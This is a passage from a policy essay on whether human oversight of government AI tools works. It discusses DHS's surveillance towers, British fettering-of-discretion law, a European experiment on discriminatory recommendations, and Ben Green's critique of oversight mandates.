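The EU has an exception for some tools that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. A supplier might claim this exception for software that summarises asylum interviews, although a summary can change which evidence a caseworker notices.

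### The Homeland Security dispute

DHS has used the "principal basis" test to keep some tools out of the high-impact category. According to Froude, the memorandum presumed that several DHS tools were high-impact, but the department decided they were not because it did not fully rely on their outputs. She argues that people can't review an output as if they had never seen it, so the output influences their decision even when they think they are using their own judgement.

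Froude's main example is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which watches the border, identifies what are probably people and alerts agents. DHS considers it not high-impact because it "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". She replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

DHS's argument is reasonable if the decision in question is an arrest. An alert that someone is walking through the desert does not establish who the person is or whether they have broken the law, and agents can find that out when they arrive. But Froude has the better argument about the decision to send agents. Sending them can itself affect a person's rights or safety, and they might never have gone there without the alert.

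DHS's reason, that it does not rely fully on the output, also does not settle whether the output is a principal basis for a decision, because a principal basis need not be the only one. A better test would be how often agents would have acted differently without the output. DHS could estimate this by comparing similar shifts with and without the alerts.

DHS's inventory labels Mobile Fortify high-impact, so Froude overstates her case when she writes that DHS has declined to classify its AI tools for immigration enforcement that way. Her objection is stronger when applied to particular tools. The memorandum lets an agency cite human review as a reason to avoid safeguards, including the training and assessment that might show whether the review works.

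### Fettering discretion in British law

British courts can also overturn a decision if an official has "fettered" her discretion by treating a rule or someone else's view as binding when the law required her to judge the case herself. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender* (1970), in which a housing minister refused planning permission because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An officer who refuses every application that the software rates red might be making the same mistake.

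Kazim and Tomlinson identify two other principles that could apply. An officer may breach them by failing to consider something relevant, which was also a concern in the legal opinion on asylum summaries, or by not making enough inquiries to understand the facts. Courts had not yet applied any of these principles to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023.

Proving that an officer overlooked evidence may be fairly simple. If a refusal letter doesn't mention a bank statement in the file, the applicant can point to the statement without showing that software caused the omission. It is much harder to prove that an officer deferred too readily to a risk rating. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the evidence to come mainly from data about patterns of decisions, which the government may not collect or publish. Even if every high-risk application was refused, a court would still need to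 know how many of the refusals were justified.

An officer can make her decision easier to defend by recording what she considered besides the output. This adds work to every case, even when she accepts the output.

### Whether overseers correct discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed an arithmetic task and a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their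 chosen applicants had performed.

One group of 460 people decided without recommendations. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

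Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair system showed no gender preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet participants did not follow either system closely. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

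These conclusions are compatible, because a system that changes only a few decisions can still disadvantage a group if those changes always go against it. A participant who sees 12 pairs has little chance of noticing this. To detect the pattern, an agency would have to compare results across many officers and cases, which an officer reviewing one file can't do.

The experiment does not show how often border or police officers would pass on discrimination. The participants worked in other fields, and the payments gave them a reason to follow a discriminatory recommendation knowingly. In interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which suggests that employers' priorities could have a similar effect at work. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions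 were right.

### Ben Green's objection and the case for review

The American scholar Ben Green makes a broader argument against these laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require, because people often fail to recognise bad outputs and their overrides can make decisions worse. He concluded that requiring oversight makes faulty tools seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the officers who use them.

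Much of the evidence from face matching supports Green's first claim. The DHS dispute gives some support to his second, since the department used the human role in decisions to justify leaving out safeguards. But neither shows that review must fail, and the child-protection cases are good evidence that it can work, since workers in Colorado and Allegheny County made good use of evidence that the scores lacked.

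The strongest reply to Green is therefore that review can work when officers have enough time, real authority to disagree, and evidence that does not come from the tool, as Colorado's teams did. The EU's rules cover authority fairly well but are vague about time and do not guarantee independent evidence.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the tool. He does not propose simply removing the officer. This process would be slow, and an agency might have to keep using a worse manual process in the meantime. But the agency could start with a small test like the one suggested for asylum summaries, planting errors and giving officers only the few minutes they would have at work to find them. If officers caught only a small share of the errors, the agency would need to give them more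 time or better evidence before relying on their review.
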